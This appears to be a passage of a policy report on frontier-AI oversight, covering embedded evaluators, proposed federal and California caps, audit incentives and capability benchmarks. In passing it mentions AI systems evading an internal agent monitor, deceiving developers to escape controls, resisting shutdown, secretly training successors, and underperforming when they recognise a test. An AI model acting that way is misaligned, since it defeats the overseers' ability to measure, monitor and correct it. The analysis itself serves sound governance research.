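Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture already uses Anthropic's coding tool more widely than any other customer. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither is available yet.

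OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo's team of six has four months to check four claims about whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. The team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

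Even limited access for outside researchers can be useful. Earlier in the year, two researchers from METR and another research group spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade that system, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

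Government supervisors inside banks have far more power than the embedded evaluators Amodei compares to them. A bank can't choose its supervisors, refuse them its records or send them home, and their agencies can order it to change its practices or remove its executives. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. Gyges is right about authority, since METR can warn the public about a dangerous model but can't stop Anthropic from using it.

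Giving supervisors power isn't enough if they are slow to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had not forced it to fix the problems in time. They also had to keep those warnings confidential. An evaluator that can publish its findings can pressure a company in a way that bank supervisors mostly can't.

### OpenAI's plan for a federal evaluator

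OpenAI published its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* in early June 2026, the same week as Trump's executive order. The blueprint would turn the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override state laws on the same risks. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. Developers would hire independent auditors every year, and private assessors certified by CAISI would also examine the developers periodically.

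CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release, though Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block releases. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology that is also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this makes the check weakest when CAISI is busiest. Giving CAISI a short extension would be safer than automatically allowing the release.

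A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend at least four times that on evaluation. Khan expects hiring to be a bigger problem for CAISI than the cost of computing, because it needs the same few experts that AI companies want and can't match what those companies pay.

Khan's larger worry is that California's law could disappear before anything was ready to replace it. Congress could override state laws with a single act, but CAISI would need years to build its staff and develop tests, and nobody yet agrees on how to measure recursive self-improvement or a loss of control. CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies it was measuring. Khan accepts that it needs their knowledge but wants a public body to have the final say on the tests, since defining them means deciding what counts as dangerous.

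Khan also asks why the assessors should be private. The US government uses private assessors to check cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to handle. Only about five companies train frontier models, so government staff could assess them directly. They would take no payment from the developer and would have easier access to classified information about weapons. Khan makes a good argument for public assessors but underrates the danger of political interference. After its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, Anthropic might reasonably prefer an assessor that officials could not easily replace if they disliked its findings.

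### Lessons from aircraft and nuclear power

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a manufacturer's employees. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

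The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing staff, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those staff reported undue pressure. The FAA had delegated work for decades, during which flying became much safer. Delegation failed here because Boeing was racing to catch up with Airbus, and the FAA had too little independent knowledge to notice what Boeing hadn't told it. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who does the delegated work and banned managers from interfering with the people doing it.

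Frontier AI developers face the same commercial pressure and make the same kind of late changes, and their regulators know even less about the product than the FAA knew about aircraft. Embedded evaluators don't work for the developer, but if the developer decides what they can see, it can still keep an important change from them.

The American nuclear industry has done better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include engineers from other companies' plants. INPO keeps its reports from the public but shows the chief executives how their plants compare, and poor ratings can raise a company's insurance costs.

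Reactor owners have a strong reason to take part, because they share the cost of one another's accidents. If the damages from an accident exceed the $500 million that private insurers cover, federal law makes every owner contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. A serious accident could also turn the public against all of them.

INPO also depends on a regulator that can shut plants down. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in 1987, after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh report on its management, and the company's top two executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns across the industry fell steeply over the next decade, although federal rules and better equipment account for some of the decline. Both INPO and the commission missed a serious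 failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

AI developers do not pay for each other's accidents, but a law could make them. In the earlier example, a $50 billion precaution reduced expected losses by only $10 billion for a company with $1 trillion to lose. If six such companies had to share the cost of a $10 trillion accident, the precaution would reduce their combined expected loss by $60 billion. The careless company still wouldn't want to pay for it, but the other five would have reason to insist, because it would reduce their expected losses by a total of $50 billion.

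The nuclear industry had another advantage that legislation can't easily reproduce. When INPO began, most of its members were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching each other how to run a plant safely. An AI developer that shared its training methods could lose its lead within months.

### Conflicts of interest, scarce experts and false assurance

SB 813 forbids payment that depends on an audit's result, but an auditor still has a reason to please the developer, because a harsh report could mean losing next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence for a stronger remedy. It describes an experiment with pollution audits at 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. Others received an auditor at random, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and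 knew that someone might repeat the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

An AI regulator could copy the central fund and the random choice of auditor fairly easily. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second auditor would need the same access to the model and agreement on how to test it. Choosing auditors at random also requires several qualified auditors, and there may not be enough.

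There is already a shortage of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on how to implement SB 53, and by the time it came out, one of its contributors had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Khan thinks such moves are almost unavoidable, because few people outside the leading developers have the necessary skills, and recommends waiting periods and rules that keep evaluators away from their former employers. There are few developers, and METR's team at Anthropic has six people, so a few hundred good evaluators could cover the whole industry, although they would be expensive.

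One objection to audits is that a weak one can be worse than none because it gives false assurance. Customers and legislators may relax once a company has passed, and Hadfield and Freedman warn that voluntary schemes can reduce political support for binding rules. Evaluators can limit the damage by stating what they could not examine, as METR did. But even a thorough and honest audit can falsely reassure people if it tests the wrong thing. Khan notes that the yearly audits in OpenAI's plan would check only whether a developer followed its own framework, however lax. The audits in the White House accord have the same weakness. State-written standards, such as those California's November report recommends, would give auditors a test that the developer did not set.

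## What a capability cap would forbid: the main proposals

Audits and embedded evaluators can reveal how dangerous a model is, but they don't stop a developer from building a stronger one. Several American proposals from the second half of 2026 would prevent that, but they limit different things. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ceiling on what any AI system can do. Anthropic's chief executive and a California state senator want to control how fast AI improves. Other proposals would limit the risk a model may pose, however capable it is.

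### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI.

The summary that Sanders and Casar published gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of fields or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

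Because it uses the word "match", Sanders' bill would also forbid a system that only equalled people across many kinds of work, which is a lower ceiling than the bill's name suggests. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" generally means AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. Sanders himself described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

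It is also unclear which people the regulator should compare a model with. The flaw-finding model might beat nearly every programmer but lose to the best professional hackers. The ability to disempower humanity is even harder to test for, because nobody can safely let a model try. Officials would have to guess from the model's performance on smaller tasks.

The bill also bans systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

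A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce all this, with advice from a board of experts. Developers would have to submit a plan before building an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage in between. It would supervise the removal of any dangerous capability it found, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

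Advanced AI development would stop until the department was running and had written its rules, so the length of the pause would depend on officials. An administration that distrusted AI could prolong the pause by working slowly, and one that wanted to beat China could end it early by writing weak rules.

Anyone who violated or tried to evade the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company.

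Such severe penalties could make developers afraid to test their own models. A developer may not know that it has built an illegal model until it runs a test, and if reporting the result could send its engineers to prison, it has a reason not to test. The department's own monitoring would help, as would a rule protecting developers that stop work and report the discovery immediately.

### Do existing models already qualify?

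OpenAI released its Astra model on the day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reports. If he was right, a model that customers could already use may have met the bill's definition of superintelligence. Executives have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their products can do, so Brockman's remark is weak evidence of Astra's abilities, though a prosecutor could still quote it in court.

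Existing models come closer to having the precursor characteristics, though how close depends largely on how a court would read those characteristics. Today's models may already help people design biological weapons, but the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was inconclusive about how much they help.

Deception is easier to find, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. A ban on the capacity to deceive humans could therefore cover most of the models now on sale. California's SB 53 uses a narrower idea, a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, and a ban based on that would cover far fewer models.

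Self-modification is also a matter of degree. A chatbot doesn't normally change its own weights while customers use it. But in his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and other companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. Whether that counts as an AI modifying its own functions depends on whether a model and its successor are the same system.

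Read broadly, then, the bill would ban leading models that people already use. Casar doesn't seem to want that, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But the line is hard to draw. A model with enough knowledge of viruses to design a vaccine, for example, also has knowledge that would help someone design a weapon. Congress could make the definition more precise by adding a comparison, for example by banning models that give a novice much more help with a weapon than textbooks and a search engine would, but officials would then have to measure the difference.

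The bill has also lost some likely allies because of its breadth. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would instruct the government to seek such an agreement.

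The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so Sanders and Casar will need to reintroduce it after 3 January. Democrats will then control both the House and the Senate, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to be unreceptive to any AI legislation. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a similar proposal in Britain.

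### Slowing the frontier by limiting research

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which proposes several ways to pace development within the United States. It defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a particular place. Lifland and colleagues called their proposals tentative, having spent less than a week on them.

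The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that only the developer's staff can use. The government could enforce it by making developers use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Customers could keep using existing models, but developers would have no chips left to train better ones. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until the government is ready for a rule that lets training resume.

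A milder version would make each company spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. A developer with a million chips would have at most 50,000 left for everything else, including private research on more capable models.

Safety research and research on better models often look alike, and a company could label almost anything as safety. The requirement to publish means auditors would not have to judge the label. They would check that the company published all the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions. A developer that used the chips to improve its products would be giving the improvements to its competitors. But any advance in capability that came out of this research would also spread quickly. For example, training chatbots on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it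 also made them much more useful to customers.

The government would measure how capable frontier models were becoming and raise or lower the 70% and 25% minimums to keep progress at the speed it wanted. The law would limit computing power, but officials would be aiming at a level of capability.

Lifland and colleagues also propose limiting which models may do AI research. Their best guess is that a company should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If that rule had applied in December 2026, developers would have had to do their research with models that finished training in March or earlier. The limit rises automatically as models age, so no official has to set a new score every few months.

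A deployment lag matters most when AI does most of the research. Without one, a new model can start improving its successor as soon as its training ends, and the successor can do the same. With a lag, nine months pass before each model is first used for research. This also delays when a model could sabotage research or secretly train the next model to share its aims.

In August, the group advised the government to choose either the compute shares or the lag. By December, it thought the two worked well together, because a limit on research computing slows progress immediately, while a lag slows it most once AI has taken over the research.

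### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. But he believes developers need to slow down enough to steer safely, and he proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

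Three of the proposals would make current good practice compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would also have to let evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.

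The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei sees this as a spectrum from AI that writes data-filtering code to AI that builds its own successor without human involvement or understanding. He considers it dangerous for any company to reach the far end, so he would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He would also let an expert agency lengthen the wait substantially. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks Amodei is the first head of a frontier developer to propose such a limit.

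Amodei's fifth principle is closer to a cap. As Parekh summarises it, the law would set capability thresholds and block the training or release of any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety and security. The developer of the flaw-finding model, for example, might not be allowed to train a more skilled version until it had secured its test environments. The principle contains no figures, so a regulator would have to decide how much extra safety to require for a given increase in capability.

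Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The delay grows because each generation of models has to wait again. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up.

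These estimates are very uncertain. They also assume, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement, while Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could release ten modest updates and argue that none was significant, even if the tenth was far better than the original.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks safety research would need many years of slower development to achieve that, longer than the American lead over China would allow. He therefore wants to pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He also prefers limits on research computing to Amodei's fifth principle. Nobody can yet reliably assess the risk of a frontier model, so any decision to block one could be disputed, while chips are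 comparatively easy to count.

Amodei wants his federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), which would leave states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks a company that obeys the law should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Both positions make it harder to accuse him of asking for a weak law that would shield Anthropic from stronger ones.

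### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would enforce it, is one of its sponsors. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls its limits "speed limits".

The bill contains both of the AI Futures Project's favourite tools. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, set out how they would work from 1 April 2027:

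- The R&D compute cap would limit the share of a developer's computing power that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- The deployment lag would start whenever a developer last changed a frontier model's weights. Until it ended, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate research on better AI.

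Both would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, counting computing and staff costs. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five companies.

Becker's bill doesn't yet specify its most important numbers, the share of computing power that may go to research and the length of the lag. If a developer now uses 60% of its computing power for research, a cap of 70% would change nothing, while a cap of 6% would cut that research by nine tenths. Legislators who support SB 27 may therefore have very different laws in mind.

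Even a strict percentage cap would not limit the total computing power a company uses for research. If the cap were 20%, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, and 400,000 after doubling its stock. A percentage cap also favours companies with many customers, because customers' use of the models adds to the total from which the research share is calculated. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon likes other parts of the bill but worries about this kind of cap, according to Mowshowitz.

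From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, could tighten the rules by limiting the rate of AI progress in other ways or requiring a minimum amount of computing for safety. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. It would rely on monthly reports from developers on what their models could do, how they had divided their computing power, and how much their employees thought AI was speeding up their work.

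Mowshowitz supports the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year ago, because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI could begin to improve itself in less than a year, and that this makes the risk worth taking. His argument depends heavily on that forecast. If self-improvement is a decade away, California has time to start with a disclosure law and learn from it.

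Other California bills overlap with SB 27. AB 1, which Mowshowitz also supports, would add embedded evaluators and tougher enforcement to SB 53. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a package introduced on the same day as SB 27 includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### How a developer could get around SB 27

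The most detailed criticism of SB 27 comes from Lifland and colleagues, who want it to pass and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They think the bill could, "quite optimistically", give the world about an extra year, but they have also published a long list of its weaknesses.

Lifland and colleagues worry most that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. A company could use the newest methods to train a model just below that threshold and use it immediately, and that model might do research better than the older, larger models that the lag allows. If the company could also run its experiments on such small models, the compute cap would no longer restrict it much either. They want Becker to remove or rewrite the exemption for models below the threshold.

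The 10^25 FLOP threshold also affects which companies the bill covers. Spending counts toward the $1 billion only if it goes to research on models above that threshold, so a company that shifted enough work to smaller models might avoid the compute cap altogether.

A frontier developer could also leave AI research to start-ups, which could use its newest model without any lag. Their work would not count towards the developer's cap, and the developer might then buy a start-up, hire its staff or copy its methods. Closing this gap would be difficult without restricting what ordinary customers may do with the models they pay for.

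The shares are also hard to measure, because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers, and the customer chips perform simpler calculations at twice the speed. The company could count operations and report that only a third of its computing went to research. Companies with several types of chip would have more such choices than companies with one.

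Outsiders would be slow to notice. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes the monthly reports as subject to independent verification. But according to Lifland and colleagues, the bill does not require this until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the compute cap begins, and the regulator has no auditing power of its own until then.

The maximum penalty also depends on a percentage that has been left blank. For each day of each violation, a developer could owe up to $1 million or that percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 1% would be $500 million a day, which no company could ignore. At 0.001%, it would be only $500,000, so the $1 million limit would apply, and a leading developer might treat that as a business expense. Only the attorney general could bring a case, and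 nobody could go to prison.

Lifland and colleagues also find the definition of the lag a little vague. It forbids a developer to use a new model's output to "materially improve" how it designs or trains frontier AI. An engineer who asks the model to fix a small bug in the training software may or may not have broken that rule. The waiting period also restarts only when the model's weights change, so a developer could give an older model better tools or more computing time for each task, which can improve its work considerably, without having to wait.

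Finally, the bill may take effect too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives May 2027 as his median estimate for AI that can do research better than people, and his co-authors expect it later that year. The bill's limits would start only a month before Kokotajlo's date. Even that is ambitious, because the legislative session does not begin in earnest until 4 January, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. California laws normally take effect the following January, and a bill that takes effect sooner generally needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

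Congress could also override it. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which has supporters in both parties, would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek. Nobody has formally introduced that draft either.

Most of these weaknesses are in the details, and legislators can fix them before they vote by extending the lag to smaller models, prescribing one method of counting and scheduling the verification earlier. The outsourcing problem and the growth of total computing power would be harder to fix, because they follow from limiting a company's share of research instead of what its models can do.

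### Limiting the risk itself

A capability ceiling could stop a powerful model that is safe, and a speed limit could slow medical research along with everything else. Lifland and colleagues therefore think the ideal law would limit risk directly. In their August proposal, independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's models and activities, and the government would punish any company whose risk exceeded a set maximum. Their example is a rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", where existential risk means the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

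They offer this figure only as an illustration, but it shows how quickly small risks add up. A company that ran a 1% risk every month would have about an 11% chance of causing such a disaster within a year. If five companies did so independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 45%. Few voters would accept that, so a real limit would have to be much lower or apply to the industry's combined risk.

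A risk limit rewards safety directly. A developer could go ahead with a model if it proved that its safeguards worked, whereas a model above a ceiling would remain illegal however safe it was. Companies would also have a reason to agree on a safer way of building AI, even one that needed ten times as much computation, because it would lower the risk for all of them.

But the number would come from human judgement. Two competent assessors could estimate the same model's risk at 0.1% and 5%, and no accident record could show which was right. Lifland and colleagues accept that this makes the system vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials. An administration that disliked a developer could find assessors who gave its models high risk estimates. A count of chips would be harder to manipulate in this way.

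Anthropic has drafted a bill that would set the limit by the amount of harm a model threatens. It would let a court block a model that imminently threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

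The figures match those in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, as a California Assembly analysis shows. Under SB 53 they determine what a developer must report, while under Anthropic's draft they would determine whether a model may stay available.

Fifty casualties is a low threshold for frontier AI, so the draft's reach would depend mostly on the word "imminently." If the flaw-finding model were helping criminals shut down hospitals, a court could act quickly. But if a new model had a 5% chance of escaping its developer's control within a year and killing millions of people, a judge might not call that harm imminent. The draft would therefore work better as an emergency measure than as a cap on capability. It would also address a complaint from June, when the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models without asking a judge.

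Amodei's November principles go further than his company's October draft. They would let the government stop internal use and training as well as commercial releases, and they refer to unacceptable risk without requiring the harm to be imminent.

### What other industry leaders want

Amodei's rivals support slower development in principle. His first essay in September called on the industry to slow the growth of frontier capability, and Parekh reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did not agree.

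In early December, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that in 2027 governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law", according to Newsweek. His wording could describe nearly any of these proposals, since a frontier might be a level of capability, a speed or a degree of risk. OpenAI's June blueprint was more specific but less restrictive, because the federal evaluator it proposed could not block a model.

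Some employees have been more definite. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both SB 27 and AB 1, that his colleague Leo Gao is very excited about them, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped Google would support them. They were speaking for themselves. A company that endorses a slower pace gives up nothing until somebody fills in the numbers, and most of the bills and principles now under discussion still lack them:

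| Proposal | What it limits | Number | Who would enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | Capability | Human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, with no test score | New federal Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled in September, not passed |
| AI Futures Project, pause | Any improvement in frontier models | 100% of computing for outside customers | Federal government | Published idea |
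| AI Futures Project, compute shares | Computing for private research | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety work | Government, with outside auditors | Published idea |
| AI Futures Project, lag | Age of the models that do AI research | About nine months | Government, with outside auditors | Published idea |
| Amodei's speed limit | Age of the models that improve future models | 60 to 90 days at first | A federal agency | Principle in an essay |
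| Amodei's thresholds | Capability without matching safety | None yet | Federal government | Principle in an essay |
| California's SB 27 | Share of computing for research, and age of the models that do it | Both blank | Office of Emergency Services adjusts the limits, attorney general sues | Introduced on 7 December |
| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | Assessed risk | For example, under 1% existential risk a month | Government, with independent assessors | Published idea |
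| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A court | Confidential draft, obtained by Politico |

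## Measuring how capable a system is

To convince a judge that a developer has built too capable a model, the government will need a number that another laboratory could reproduce, and evidence that the number reflects the danger legislators had in mind. Neither the Sanders-Casar bill nor Amodei's set of principles contains such a number.

### Combining many tests into one score

Developers usually compare models with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that each produce a score out of 100%. A single benchmark would make a poor legal limit because it can only distinguish models within a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Most benchmarks also become too easy within months or years of release.

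The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who have answered different questions. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

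GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a capability of 2.65 on this scale. WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so *α(C − D)* is 2.65 and the expected score is 93%. Now take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. For GPT-5, *α(C − D)* is 2 × (2.65 − 3), or −0.7, and the expected score is only 33%. The same sums for an older model, GPT-4o, give this comparison:

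| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Harder, invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 33% |

Nobody can observe a model's capability or a benchmark's difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the scores models have achieved. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models' scores link those benchmarks.

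Epoch's published index uses arbitrary units, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best models' scores rose by an average of about 13 points a year up to late 2025.

The method is cheap and its code is public, which would help in court. But a defence lawyer could object that the score depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight. New results can also change the scores of old models, so a model could cross a legal limit without anyone altering it.

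The index is also too imprecise for a sharp line. In its figures for December 2025, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152.03, with an error range from about 149 to 157. A limit of 152 would have made the model illegal for exceeding it by 0.03 points, far less than the uncertainty in the score. Legislators would also find it hard to explain why they chose 152, since a score on this scale doesn't clearly show what harm a model could do.

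### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon is easier to explain to a judge. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half of the tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish each in minutes.

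A law would have to specify the success rate as well as the task length. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. Someone who wants a model to run a company's accounts cares about the 80% figure, since half-finished accounts are useless. A hacker who can try again after each failure may care more about the 50% figure.

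The horizon is hard to estimate for the strongest models of 2026. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks of about that length, but it has few that take a person more than a day. When a model completes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of failures, and one failure more or fewer can move it by many hours. METR can write longer tasks, but it must then pay experts to spend days or weeks on each. METR describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

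Measuring capability will get harder. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon rises closely with the capability score they give it. Extending the trend, they projected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of about 3 to 30 weeks. Checking the central figure would mean finding people to work for 17 weeks on each task, and models would probably have improved again before those people finished.

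### How tests go wrong

A cap based on a bad measurement can allow a dangerous model that scores below the limit or block a harmless one that scores above it.

A cap is too lax if it relies on a test that has become too easy. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a much better model can't score much higher, and mistakes in the answer key may keep both below 100%. A regulator using such a test might see no difference between a model as good as a competent programmer and one better than any programmer alive.

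A cap will also be too lax if testers underestimate a model because they use it badly. A model with a web browser, software for running code and carefully written instructions can do far more than the same model in a plain chat window. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) therefore made separate forecasts for models with ordinary tools and prompts and for models with tools and prompts that researchers had worked to improve. Criminals will also improve their tools and prompts if it is profitable. A cap would be too strict if the regulator tested a model with more computing power than any real user could afford.

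A score can also go out of date. After a model passes the official test, its developer or customers may build better tools for it or let it work longer on each problem. The flaw-finding model could become more dangerous this way without any change to its weights, so a cap that relies on one test could be too lax a year later. Repeating the test would help but cost more.

A cap on overall capability can be too loose or too strict because models are better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Google models showed the reverse. A cap on the overall score could therefore allow a model that is mediocre at most tasks but very good at breaking into computers, or forbid one that is excellent at mathematics and history but useless to a hacker.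 Developers can also make a cap too strict by training their models heavily for particular benchmarks, because those models may score higher than their real usefulness justifies.

Developers that would lose money from a high score have a reason to prefer a low one, and a model may do worse than it can if it recognises a test. A low score from either cause would make a cap too lax.

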